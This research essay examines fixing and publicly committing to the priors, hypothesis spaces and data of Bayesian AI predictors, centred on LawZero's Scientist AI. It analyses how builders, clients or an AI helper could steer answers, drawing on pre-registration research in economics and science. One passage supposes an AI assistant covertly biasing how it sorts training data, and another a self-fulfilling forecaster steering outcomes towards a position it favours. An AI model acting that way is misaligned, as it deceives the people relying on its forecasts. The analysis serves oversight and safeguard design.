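# Pre-registering and publicly committing to the priors and hypothesis spaces of AI predictors

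## What does it mean to fix an AI predictor's prior in public, and why do it?

An AI predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability, without acting on the world itself. Many designs follow Bayesian statistics. The system starts from a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before considering the evidence at hand, and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Two predictors with the same evidence but different priors can give different answers without either making a mistake, so whoever picks the prior has some control over the answers.

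Fixing the prior in public is a way to limit that control. The builder chooses the prior, the hypotheses the system can consider and the code that runs it, and puts them on record before anyone asks a question. Scientists do something similar when they pre-register a study by depositing a dated plan of the analysis before they see the results. The builder can also use a cryptographic commitment, a short published value that fixes a file without revealing it and can later be used to prove that nobody changed it.

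### One piece of evidence, three answers

Suppose a drug company asks a predictor whether its new drug damages the liver. Call that hypothesis H, and let its only rival be that the drug is harmless. A blood test in a small trial comes back high. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence, and here the high reading is three times likelier under H than under the rival. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the probability of H once the evidence is in. The rule is simplest in odds:

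$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}$$

The first factor on the right is 3, whatever the prior. The second is up to whoever sets the prior.

| Prior for H | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |

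A regulator who blocks any drug with a more than 50% chance of causing liver damage would approve this one under the first prior and block it under the other two.

Bayes' rule can also be used to work backwards from a desired answer to the prior that produces it. A company that already knows the reading and wants the answer to be 0.10 needs prior odds of 1 to 27, or a prior of about 0.036. It can choose that prior without altering the evidence or breaking a rule of probability.

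The prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Five independent readings of the same strength multiply the odds by 243, which raises priors of 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.98 and 0.999. For most purposes, these are the same answer. The prior matters most when there is little evidence, as tends to be the case for a new drug.

Changing the *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations to which the prior gives any probability at all, can also change the prediction. Suppose a contaminated sample is as likely as liver damage to produce the high reading. If damage, harmlessness and contamination each have a prior of one third, the posterior for damage is 3/7, or about 0.43. If contamination is left out and the prior is split evenly between the other two, the posterior for damage is 0.75. No later evidence can bring contamination back, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, and a prior of zero always gives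 a posterior of zero.

### The Scientist AI

The most developed design for a predictor of this kind is the Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the release announcing the design's safety case, Bengio contrasts it with current systems, which learn "to imitate, to please". The worry is that such training can produce goals nobody asked for. The Scientist AI is meant instead to explain its data and report what it believes.

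*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the design formally. The Predictor, $Q$, takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output is 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

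The training data are first sorted, in a step the designers call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with pages that declare the Earth flat. The Predictor would learn more about the people who write such pages, and could treat the shape of the Earth as an open question to be settled by evidence. The sorted dataset, $D_n$, holds $n$ observations and stays fixed throughout the training run.

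The prior, $P_0$, assigns probabilities to causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable in the world depends on others. Bengio and colleagues want it to be broad and neutral, and suggest one that favours short programs over long ones. Every causal model must get a probability above zero, so in theory the prior excludes no hypothesis that the language can express. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, which is the only target of training. The training objective is zero when $Q$ equals $P_n$ on every query and positive otherwise. It must not include any signal that depends on what happens after people act on an answer, a property the designers call consequence invariance.

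Nobody can sum over every possible explanation, so a second trained component, the Explainer (a *hypothesis generator*), proposes a handful of statements that might bear on a query. $Q$ assigns them probabilities and averages over them. When a source in the data claims something, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals, but it is otherwise largely free in what it proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only $Q$ has to be neutral, since it can reject misleading suggestions from the Explainer. That seems right for bad hypotheses the Explainer proposes, but it is less convincing for good ones it leaves out. If the Explainer never proposes contamination, $Q$ can't take it into account, and an average over a few samples can drift from 0.43 towards 0.75.

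The guardrail is the last step. Before releasing an answer, the system uses $Q$ to estimate how likely a designated harm would be with and without the answer's release. If release would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that the answer would lead to harm, so the user gets no number.

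All this is still being designed. For instance, Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

### What a unique target leaves open

The prior $P_0$, the data $D_n$ and the query together determine exactly one posterior value, provided the prior gives the context and data some probability. The trained system therefore has one right answer to approximate and no discretion over what that answer is. Whoever supplies $P_0$ and $D_n$ has the remaining discretion.

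One condition of Bengio and colleagues' safety argument is that the prior and the dataset be "purely epistemic inputs", meaning that nobody chose them for the effects of the resulting answers. They acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection to steer towards harm, but treat this as a separate concern outside their analysis. They add that selecting data this way would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, though the second point doesn't apply to someone who does it on purpose.

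Consequence invariance doesn't help either, as one of their own toy examples shows. A marker sits on the number line and moves one step left or right at each tick. A forecast of its next step influences the step, so that any published probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A predictor that favors position +5 could exploit this by forecasting that the marker will probably move right whenever it is below +5 and probably move left whenever it is above. Each forecast is accurate, and the marker ends up hovering around +5.

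The formal definition of consequence invariance is meant to exclude such a predictor. It requires the predictor's answers to stay the same under every shuffle of future events that leaves the prior and the past unchanged. If the prior treats left and right as mirror images, any pull towards +5 needs an equal pull towards −5, so the steering scheme fails the test.

Bengio and colleagues write that the definition gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". A footnote describes an extreme case in which the prior puts all its weight on one self-fulfilling forecaster, so the posterior equals that forecaster and passes the test. The forecaster that pushes the marker to +5 could fill this role. A lopsided prior has fewer symmetries, so there are fewer shuffles to check, and the posterior is consequence-invariant whatever the prior. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition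 the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

The central safety theorem has the same dependence. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, and the factor by which training can raise that share. But "dangerous" here means that deployment raises the log-odds of harm too far *as judged by* $P_n$. If a tilted prior makes $P_n$ blind to some hazard, the guardrail underestimates the hazard and the theorem's yardstick underestimates it too. (Some tilts would do little damage. A prior that shifts the log-odds of harm equally with and without the answer cancels out of the guardrail's comparison. One that discounts the route from answer to harm does not.)

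Bengio and colleagues address a related worry, that the posterior might come to favour a hypothesis in which a hidden malicious agent lies behind the data. They argue that such a hypothesis would show up when someone asks the system for its explanations, and would raise its estimates of harm. That is a fair reply about a hypothesis inside the posterior, but an explanation trace might not reveal a tilt in the starting weights that the prior gives each hypothesis. To find the tilt, an outsider would need to read the prior or compare the system's answers with those from a different prior.

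### Who might steer

*Steering* here means choosing the prior, hypotheses, data or settings so that the answers favour a wanted conclusion. The developer has the best opportunity because it makes all of these choices anyway, and it may sell the predictor to industries that care about the results. An insider at the developer might change a weighting or drop a source without the firm's knowledge. A client could ask for a version "adapted to our sector". In the liver example, the client could steer the answers without mentioning priors, by having its own trial report filed as a measurement and the critics' report filed as a communication act. The system would then condition on the first as true and on the second only as something somebody said.

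The fourth candidate is an AI system that helps build the predictor. The design automates contextualization, so a model sorts millions of records and no person reviews each decision. Bengio and colleagues expect the design to be partly robust against poisoned data, since a planted claim has to compete with other explanations, but they say this does not rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself. An AI helper with a preference about later answers could act on it while sorting the records, long before anyone asks the predictor a question.

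### Fix, publish or commit, ask, check

The basic scheme has four steps.

1. **Fix.** The builder lists in one *manifest* everything that can change an answer: the prior, the hypothesis generator, the dataset, the model code and weights, the guardrail threshold, the random seeds.
2. **Publish or commit.** The builder releases the files, or keeps them private and releases a cryptographic commitment to them, with a date that outsiders can verify.
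3. **Ask.** Users put their queries only after that date, and keep a record of each query with its context.
4. **Check.** An outsider runs the committed files on the recorded query and compares the results, or verifies a proof that the builder supplies.

The drug company needed to know the question and the blood test before it could solve for a prior of 0.036. Under the scheme, the prior is already on record by then, which prevents *after-the-fact choice*, where someone picks the prior to fit a known query. The scheme does not prevent a *standing bias*, a lean that the builder put into the prior before committing and that affects every later answer. For example, a builder who expects a lot of questions about drugs can commit to a prior that is lenient towards drugs in general.

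The meaning of "before" is also somewhat ambiguous. Scientists who pre-register a study commit to a plan before they have the data. A predictor's builder may well have $D_n$ while still choosing $P_0$, and can then test priors on likely questions before committing to one. Under a strict version of the scheme, the builder would commit to the prior before anyone assembles the dataset. That is feasible for a prior that somebody writes down, but much harder for one that exists only in a trained network's weights.

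The steps come from separate literatures, and nobody appears to have combined them into a detailed proposal for the priors of AI predictors. Bengio and colleagues come close in one respect by requiring explicit, audited criteria for every choice the surrounding code makes about which answers to release, but they don't ask for a public record of $P_0$.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, fixes the predictor's answering rule in advance. The rule addresses forecasts that can affect the outcome they predict. If a founder's investors read the forecast, announcing a 0.1 chance of success may make 0.1 correct, and announcing 0.9 may make 0.9 correct, so a predictor that picks between them is making a decision about the founder's life. Heitzig would have it report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. This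 leaves the predictor nothing to choose, but the rule takes as given the predictor's estimates of how people would react to each possible answer, and those estimates depend on a prior. Heitzig mentions sensitivity to the prior as another natural use for set-valued answers. In the liver example the report would be "0.43 to 0.92", and someone would still have to decide which priors the range should cover.

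The closest model for the first step is the form proposed in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023). Researchers register the outcome, the data, the filters and the measure of success before they train a model, and then the method, the settings and the random seeds before they test it. The form is meant to keep test scores honest, and it has no entry for a prior. Six doctoral students tried it on a survey about depression in teenagers. Several wrote down a general direction where the form required an exact plan. One considered registering two ways to fill in missing values, and another noticed only at the second stage that no random seed had been set. Gaps like these in a predictor's manifest would leave choices open until after the query.

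The proposal closest to the whole scheme concerns AI judges. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the investment firm's research lab, examines markets where people bet on events and then dispute what happened. For example, people bet more than six million dollars on Venezuela's presidential election, in which the government declared one winner and observers alleged fraud. Hall proposes naming an exact language model version and prompt when the contract opens, committing both to a blockchain, letting traders inspect them, and later running that model with that prompt to settle the contract. This follows the scheme's order of fixing, committing and then asking, but the model rules on past events instead of forecasting.

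Hall concedes that the model will have biases, and that somebody could poison its training data far in advance. He argues that the judge has to be predictable but not necessarily right, because traders who know the model's biases can adjust their bets, and those who dislike the setup can stay out. That works for a market, but a patient whose treatment depends on a regulator's predictor can't adjust for its prior or opt out, so the choice of which prior to put on record matters much more for that kind of predictor.

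## How much influence does early fixing take from whoever chooses the prior?

If the drug company in the liver example has to commit early, it can no longer work backwards to a prior of 0.036, but it can still guess what regulators will ask and choose a prior that suits its guesses. How much influence it keeps depends on how well it guesses and how much the questions have in common.

### Splitting the influence in two

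Let $\Pi$ be the set of priors that a fair-minded critic would accept, and let $\ell(p,q)$ be the log-odds of the favoured answer to query $q$ under prior $p$. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even chance is 0.) Someone who chooses late can use a different prior for each query, and takes whichever gives the largest $\ell$. Someone who chooses early has to use one prior throughout and can only aim for the largest average. Write $\bar\ell(q)$ for the average of $\ell(p,q)$ over all the priors in $\Pi$, which is what a blind pick yields in expectation. Then the late chooser's total influence is

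$$E_q\big[\max_p \ell(p,q)\big] - E_q\big[\bar\ell(q)\big] = \underbrace{E_q\big[\max_p \ell(p,q)\big] - \max_p E_q\big[\ell(p,q)\big]}_{\text{after-the-fact choice}} + \underbrace{\max_p E_q\big[\ell(p,q)\big] - E_q\big[\bar\ell(q)\big]}_{\text{standing bias}}$$

The after-the-fact term is never negative, because a late chooser could pick the same prior every time. Early fixing removes that term but does not change the standing bias.

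Fixing the prior early also forces some consistency. A rule that assigns a new prior to each query is not itself a prior, and its answers can contradict each other. A firm could use the same evidence to tell one client that a drug probably damages the liver and another that it probably doesn't. Under a single prior, those two probabilities must add up to one. A builder who wants to sell favourable answers to both sides of a dispute therefore needs to choose priors after the queries arrive.

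### An illustration with eight priors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\Pi$ contains eight defensible priors. Each prior shifts the log-odds on each query by an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A shift of one standard deviation moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.62 or 0.38.

| How the chooser picks | Average gain per query (log-odds) | An even chance becomes |
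|---|---|---|
| The most favourable prior, after each query | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Once, for the best average over 100 foreseen queries | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Once, blind | 0 | 0.50 |
| Once, for a single foreseen query | 0.71 on that query, 0 on the rest | 0.67 on that query, 0.50 on the rest |

The largest of eight independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.42. Each prior's effect on a single query has a standard deviation of 0.5, so picking the best of eight priors for one query gains half of that, or 0.71. Averaging over 100 queries shrinks the standard deviation to 0.05, and the gain shrinks in proportion. In general, someone who picks once for $m$ foreseen queries gains $0.71/\sqrt{m}$ on each, so with ten queries the gain is 0.23.

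Early fixing therefore removes nine tenths of the influence of a chooser who cares equally about a hundred unrelated questions, but none of the influence of one who cares about a single question and sees it coming. A drug company with one product up for approval is in roughly that position. The company doesn't need to foresee the evidence either. With two simple hypotheses, the posterior log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a favorable prior shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the blood test shows. The company would need to know the test result in advance only if it wanted the posterior probability to be an exact figure, such as 0.10.

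Poor foresight reduces the chooser's gain. If the company's estimates of the eight effects correlate with the true effects at only 0.5, it keeps half the gain, about 0.36.

A longer list of priors gives the chooser only a little more influence. The best of 100 priors raises the log-odds by 1.25 on average and the best of 1,000 raises them by 1.62, which moves an even chance to 0.78 and 0.83. But these figures assume that every prior on the list has a modest effect, which is guaranteed only if the choice of priors is restricted. Economists face a similar problem when they fit a model by making it reproduce a few hand-picked statistics, called moments. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) proves that a free choice of moments can make any parameter value the unique solution, often with little increase in the standard errors that the model implies. Its suggested remedies include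 restricting the choice of moments and committing to it early, and both also apply to priors. Committing early is not enough if every prior is permitted, because someone who foresees a query can still choose a prior that gives any answer they want.

### When queries share a lean

The 0.07 depends on the effects being independent across queries, which is optimistic. A prior over causal models gives weight to mechanisms, and one mechanism affects the answers to many queries. For example, a prior that gives little weight to immune reactions as a cause of liver damage lowers the predicted odds of harm for every drug that might cause such a reaction.

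To see what this does, let each prior's effect be the sum of a lean common to all the queries and a part specific to each. Let $\rho$ be the common lean's share of the variance. Someone who picks once for the best average over $m$ foreseen queries now gains, per query,

$$0.71 \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

With 100 queries and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the gain is 0.24, more than three times the figure for independent effects. At a $\rho$ of 0.5 it is 0.51, which moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62 on every query. Adding queries barely reduces the gain, because averaging removes only the query-specific parts of the effects and leaves the lean they share. With a million queries and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the gain would still be 0.50.

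A biased prior matters for the safety argument behind the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. That is reasonable for accidents in training, but a prior biased towards underestimating harm coordinates those errors, and training then pulls the Predictor towards them.

### Could a formula choose the prior?

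A builder might try to give up the choice of prior by adopting a general formula. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the hypothesis's description length, the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis down "in some language". Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 100 bits starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. This is a way to make Occam's razor exact, and it seems to leave nobody any influence over the prior.

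What it leaves is the language. A standard result in the theory of computation, the invariance theorem, limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, somebody can write an interpreter for B in A. Put that interpreter in front of any program in B and the result is a program in A. So for every hypothesis $h$,

$$L_A(h) \le L_B(h) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on $h$. The same holds in the other direction, with another constant. A change of language can therefore lengthen or shorten a description by at most a constant number of bits.

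The change matters only if it favours one hypothesis over another, because lengthening every description equally has no effect once the weights are scaled to sum to one. Suppose a new language makes "the drug is harmless" 5 bits shorter relative to "the drug damages the liver", a difference of less than one character of ordinary program text. The odds then shift by $2^5$, a factor of 32. With an even prior, the high blood test in the liver example gave a posterior of 0.75 for damage. With the 5 bits against damage, the posterior odds are 3 to 32, a probability of about 0.09, and it would take four high readings instead of one to bring damage above one half. In log-odds the shift is 3.47, nearly five times what the late chooser gained by picking among eight priors.

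Such differences could arise more naturally under the proposal in Bengio's essay. Bengio expects established human theories to get a better prior than new ones, because the system can refer to them by their place in "the encyclopedia of human knowledge", for instance with a bibliographic reference, whereas a new theory has to be spelled out. He counts this as an advantage, since the system is then less likely to overlook a theory that people already have. That seems right, but it makes the encyclopedia part of the prior. A catalogue of about a million entries needs 20 bits per entry if all the codes have the same length. An editor who gives some entries 15-bit codes multiplies their weight by 32. An entry that the editor leaves out has to be written in full, which might take hundreds of bits.

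Enough evidence will overcome any fixed number of bits. Each reading that is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under another provides about 1.6 bits of evidence, and $c$ doesn't grow as readings accumulate. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that $c$ is small, and for any single hypothesis somebody can design a language that describes it in one bit. The formula replaces the choice of a prior with the choice of a language, and choosing the language after the query allows as much steering as choosing the prior then. A builder who uses such a formula would therefore have to include the language and its catalogue in the manifest.

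### Binding an analyst with an interest in the result

Economists have a formal theory of what early commitment achieves when one party analyses data and another has to act on the report. The theory is about people running experiments rather than AI predictors, but a predictor's builder is in much the same position as the analyst.

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) studies a game whose players could be a drug company and a regulator. The company always wants approval, and it knows things about the drug that the regulator doesn't. The regulator first announces how it will decide. The company then sends a message, such as a pre-analysis plan, before seeing its data, which is a collection of statistics. After seeing the data, it chooses which statistics to report. It can hide results but can't falsify them. The regulator doesn't know which results exist, so the company can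 always say that a missing trial never took place.

Kasy and Spiess prove that a decision rule can work in this game only if reporting an extra result never hurts the company and the company has no reason to misstate its private knowledge in the message. The second condition is mathematically the same as the one for a proper scoring rule, a way of paying forecasters so that honest reports maximize their expected pay.

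When the company and the regulator want different things, the regulator can use the company's private knowledge only if the company sends its message before seeing the data. After seeing the data, the company would claim to have known whatever suits the results, so no workable rule could make use of what it knows. The early message therefore prevents cheating and also lets an expert with a conflict of interest contribute. If the two parties want the same thing, the early message is unnecessary.

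For hypothesis tests, Kasy and Spiess work out the best arrangement. The company may name any test $t$ of the complete data, provided its false-positive rate stays under the cap. Later the regulator runs that test and assumes the worst about anything missing. If the company reports the results $X_I$, the regulator rejects the hypothesis of no effect with probability

$$b(X_I, I) = \inf_{X' :\, X'_I = X_I} t(X')$$

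which is the lowest value the test could take on any complete dataset that agrees with the report.

In one of their examples, the drug has up to ten trial sites, and each site's result exists with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. A regulator who applies a 5% test to whatever the company reports will declare a useless drug effective almost half the time. A regulator who requires all ten results avoids this but almost never recognises an effective drug. If the company has to say beforehand which sites have results, and the regulator holds it to that list, the false positive rate is exactly 5%, and the test detects real effects far more often than the best test without a plan.

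The theorem does not carry over neatly to a committed prior, for two reasons. First, Kasy and Spiess assume that the company and the regulator start from a common prior and differ only in their private information and goals. This sets aside problems that come from divergent beliefs, but with a predictor, those beliefs are the problem. Second, a regulator can check that a proposed test respects the cap on false positives without trusting the company's opinions about the drug. Nobody has a comparable check for a prior, so a regulator who accepted any prior with an early date would be like one who accepted any test with no cap.

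In an earlier paper, *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, Spiess (2017) points out that an investigator who commits early can still commit to an estimator that leans towards the result she wants. A good Bayesian estimator usually adjusts the raw estimate some way towards the investigator's prior expectation. An investigator with an agenda can adjust it towards her preferred value instead, and an outsider can't tell the difference. Spiess therefore has a designer, such as a journal or a drug agency, restrict the choice of estimators as well as require early commitment.

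The restriction is to fix the *bias*, the average gap between the estimate and the truth over repetitions of the experiment. Suppose the investigator wants her estimate $\hat\tau$ of the true effect $\tau$ to land near some target $t$. Her expected squared miss is

$$E\big[(\hat\tau - t)^2\big] = \text{Var}(\hat\tau) + (\text{bias} + \tau - t)^2$$

Once the designer has fixed the bias, whoever chooses the prior can't change the last term. They can only reduce the variance, which the designer also wants.

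Spiess illustrates this with one worker in a job-training experiment. The worker would earn \$1,190 with the training and \$1,080 without it, so the true effect is \$110. A coin flip decides whether he gets it, so the investigator sees only one of the two figures. She first guesses his earnings from what she knows about similar workers, then doubles the difference between the figure she sees and her guess, reversing the sign if he got no training. With a guess of \$1,100, the estimate is \$180 if he gets the training and \$40 if he doesn't, which averages \$110. With an absurd guess of \$5,000, the two estimates would be −\$7,620 and \$7,840, which still average \$110. Her expertise makes the estimate more precise, but its average stays the same even if her guess is uninformed or biased by an agenda.

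The main theorem is that some fixed-bias rule is the best a designer can do against the worst kind of investigator. It holds when treatment is random with known odds, outcomes take finitely many values, and the investigator minimises squared distance from some target. In the abstract of the 2025 *Econometrica* version, Spiess writes more cautiously that unbiasedness "can align" the two parties' preferences. But in the lecture slides *Econometrics with Misaligned Preferences* (2023), Spiess notes that the rule doesn't align an investigator who hopes to find no effect. A noisy estimate suits such an investigator well. A company that tests its own drug for side effects may be an example.

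A predictor can't simply adopt the zero-bias rule, which works because the coin flip ties the estimate to the truth whatever anyone believes. A query about liver damage with a single blood test involves no coin flip, and a prior would serve no purpose if it could never influence the answer.

Another analogy in the slides carries over better. A school principal who doesn't trust a teacher's generosity can fix the average grade and let the teacher decide who gets which grade. The equivalent for a predictor would be to allow only priors whose answers to a public panel of reference queries average to an agreed figure. In the eight-prior illustration with a $\rho$ of 0.5, removing the common lean would cut the gain over 100 queries from 0.51 to 0.05. Applying the analogy to predictors is an extrapolation from Spiess, and nobody appears to have worked it out. Someone would also have to set the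 agreed figure, and would then control the average.

Binding also has drawbacks. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) models honest researchers who register the analysis that looks best beforehand, then learn from the data that another would have been better. Nobody can write down the right response to every contingency in advance, and the paper mentions one project whose follow-up work took ten more plans, 368 pages in all. In the model, such researchers report both the planned result and the improved one. A builder who discovers a flaw in a committed prior could likewise publish the revised answer next to the one it had committed to give.

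Kasy and Spiess estimate a related loss, using a calibrated example about incentives for effort. If the analyst knows which data will exist, a simple plan detects an effect 50% of the time and the best possible plan 52%. If the analyst doesn't know, the figures are 26% and 32%, so the loss from committing to a simple plan is larger when the data are harder to foresee.

### Does it matter when somebody wrote the prior down?

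A strict Bayesian could object that it doesn't matter when someone chose a prior, because Bayes' rule doesn't include the date. Two people with the same prior and the same blood test result must reach the same probability, even if one chose the prior last year and the other this morning.

The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz made a similar point about hypotheses in 1977. According to the likelihood principle, data bear on hypotheses only through the likelihoods. Rosenkrantz wrote that this implies "the irrelevance of predesignation", so it doesn't matter whether someone thought of a hypothesis beforehand or invented it to explain known effects. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) quotes the passage and gives the reply of an error statistician, someone who judges a method by how often it leads people astray. On this view, when a researcher hunts for a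 hypothesis that fits, the Bayesian assessment stays the same but the probability of reaching it in error goes up. In the eight-prior illustration, for example, each of the late chooser's answers follows correctly from its prior, yet questions that should get an even chance get about 0.67.

Bengio and colleagues' definition of honesty fits the Bayesian side. If someone reads the blood test and then sets a predictor's prior to 0.036, the predictor still counts as honest, because the definition rules out preferences in the predictor but not in the person who chose the prior.

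Philosophers of science have long disputed almost the same question. They call it *prediction* when a theory implies a result that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and *accommodation* when the result was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines *predictivism* as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when it was predicted than when it was accommodated. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among predictivism's supporters, and Mill and Keynes among its opponents.

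Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that it matters in itself whether a theory came before the data. On accounts of this kind, what matters is whether somebody used the data to build the theory. If that is right, a timestamp on a prior is valuable only as evidence that the query played no part in the choice. A builder could pick a prior late, by lottery, without doing anything wrong. But if a builder guesses the query correctly and chooses a prior to suit it, the query has been used even though the commitment came early, and nobody could tell this from the timestamp.

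Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, or fitting a theory to the accidents of one dataset. For priors, one guard would be to disclose how many the builder tried. A reader who knew that the builder had picked the best of eight could subtract 0.71 from the log-odds and be right on average. The reader can't make that correction if the builder keeps the search secret. Hitzig and Stegenga (2020), in *The Problem of New Evidence*, take a similarly qualified view from within Bayesian theory, arguing that p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result, is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. They also warn that an analysis labelled "confirmatory" may confirm very little.

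A Bayesian can answer that the reader of a forecast has evidence beyond the blood test, namely that this builder chose this prior at this time. Suppose a regulator receives an answer of 0.67 from the predictor in the illustration. If the builder committed blind, the expected effect of the choice is zero, and the regulator has no reason to correct the figure. If the builder chose after seeing the query and wanted a high answer, the expected effect is 0.71, and the regulator should read the figure as roughly an even chance. Both readings obey Bayes' rule, because the date is evidence about how the builder picked the prior, and so about how far to rely on it. Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier, in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, defend pre-registration on similar Bayesian grounds, arguing that it makes readers less uncertain about the procedure that produced a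 result.

The objection is still correct for anyone who reasons alone. A regulator with a well-considered prior of its own can take the likelihoods, do the calculation and ignore the builder's dates. Kasy and Spiess agree, noting that single decision-makers have no reason to "cheat themselves". Commitment becomes valuable when someone has to rely on another party's prior and suspects that party's motives. This will usually be the case with an AI predictor, since few of its users could write down a prior over causal models, let alone compute with it.

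An early commitment can also be a reason for suspicion. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are less likely to be fabricated than predicted data, because someone with a prediction on record has a motive to make the data match it. By the same reasoning, a builder who has made a public commitment has a new motive to interfere with the evidence that goes into the predictor.

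A blind, early, honest choice can still give an arbitrary answer. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* considers a researcher who could analyse the same data in several equally justifiable ways and get different results. It argues that the researcher should conclude that the data can't settle the question, and that pre-registering one arbitrary path will probably just make people more confident in its result. In the illustration, the eight priors would typically turn an even chance into answers ranging from about 0.33 to 0.67. A builder who commits to one of them at random gains no influence, but the user sees only one number from that range and can't tell how wide the range is.

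## Has pre-registration worked in science?

Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have pre-registered thousands of study plans, and others have compared those plans with the published papers. These comparisons are the best available evidence on how much an early public commitment restrains the person who makes it.

### The problem and three ways of dealing with it

Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines an unscrupulous economist whose experiment had no effect on anything. She can choose among 100 outcomes, and about five of them will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance. If she reports only those, readers will think the experiment worked.

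This is a crude form of p-hacking. Honest researchers can do a milder version without noticing, for example by deciding that an outlier looks suspicious only after seeing that it spoils the result. A researcher might also find a pattern in the data and write the paper as if she had predicted it, a related practice called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Journals make things worse by preferring significant results, which leaves many null results unpublished. This is called *publication bias*.

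Researchers can commit themselves in three main ways:

| Form | What goes on record | Who reviews it before the data come in | What happens if the result is null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | A few required fields, such as the main outcomes | Usually nobody | Journals can turn the paper down |
| Pre-analysis plan | Hypotheses, variables, statistical models, rules for cleaning the data | Usually nobody | Journals can turn the paper down |
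| Registered report | A full plan, submitted to a journal | Editors and peer reviewers | The journal has already agreed to publish |

The American Economic Association opened its registry for randomised trials in 2013. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, describe the registry's required fields as skeletal. Researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan, and about half do, but the registry does not vet these plans. Psychologists use the term "pre-registration" more strictly, and theirs normally include a plan.

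Registered reports began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, although a parapsychology journal had tried something similar decades earlier. In 2018, the *Journal of Development Economics* started a pilot, which Foster, Karlan and colleagues describe in *Pre-Results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*.

### Registration with and without a plan

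Because attaching a plan was optional, Brodeur and colleagues could compare economists who registered a plan with those who registered only the basics. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles, covering the randomised trials that 15 leading economics journals published from 2018 to 2021. In 83 of the articles, the researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included a plan.

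Their first method was a *caliper test*. A z-statistic tells you how many standard errors a result lies from zero, and a result counts as significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic is above 1.96. Without any manipulation, there should be about as many results slightly below 1.96 as slightly above it. A surplus above the line suggests that researchers nudged their results over it or that journals rejected the ones below. (The test can't tell which.)

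Among results within 0.5 of the significance threshold, the share that was significant was 2 percentage points lower in registered trials than in unregistered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.449). The gap was still under 3 points after adjusting for the authors and journals.

The second method, which Kasy developed with the economist Isaiah Andrews, estimates how many times as likely a significant result is to be published as an insignificant one. A value of 1 would mean no publication bias.

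| Trials | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not pre-registered | 1.67 |
| Pre-registered | 1.65 |
| Pre-registered, no plan | 2.09 |
| Pre-registered, with a plan | 1.38 |

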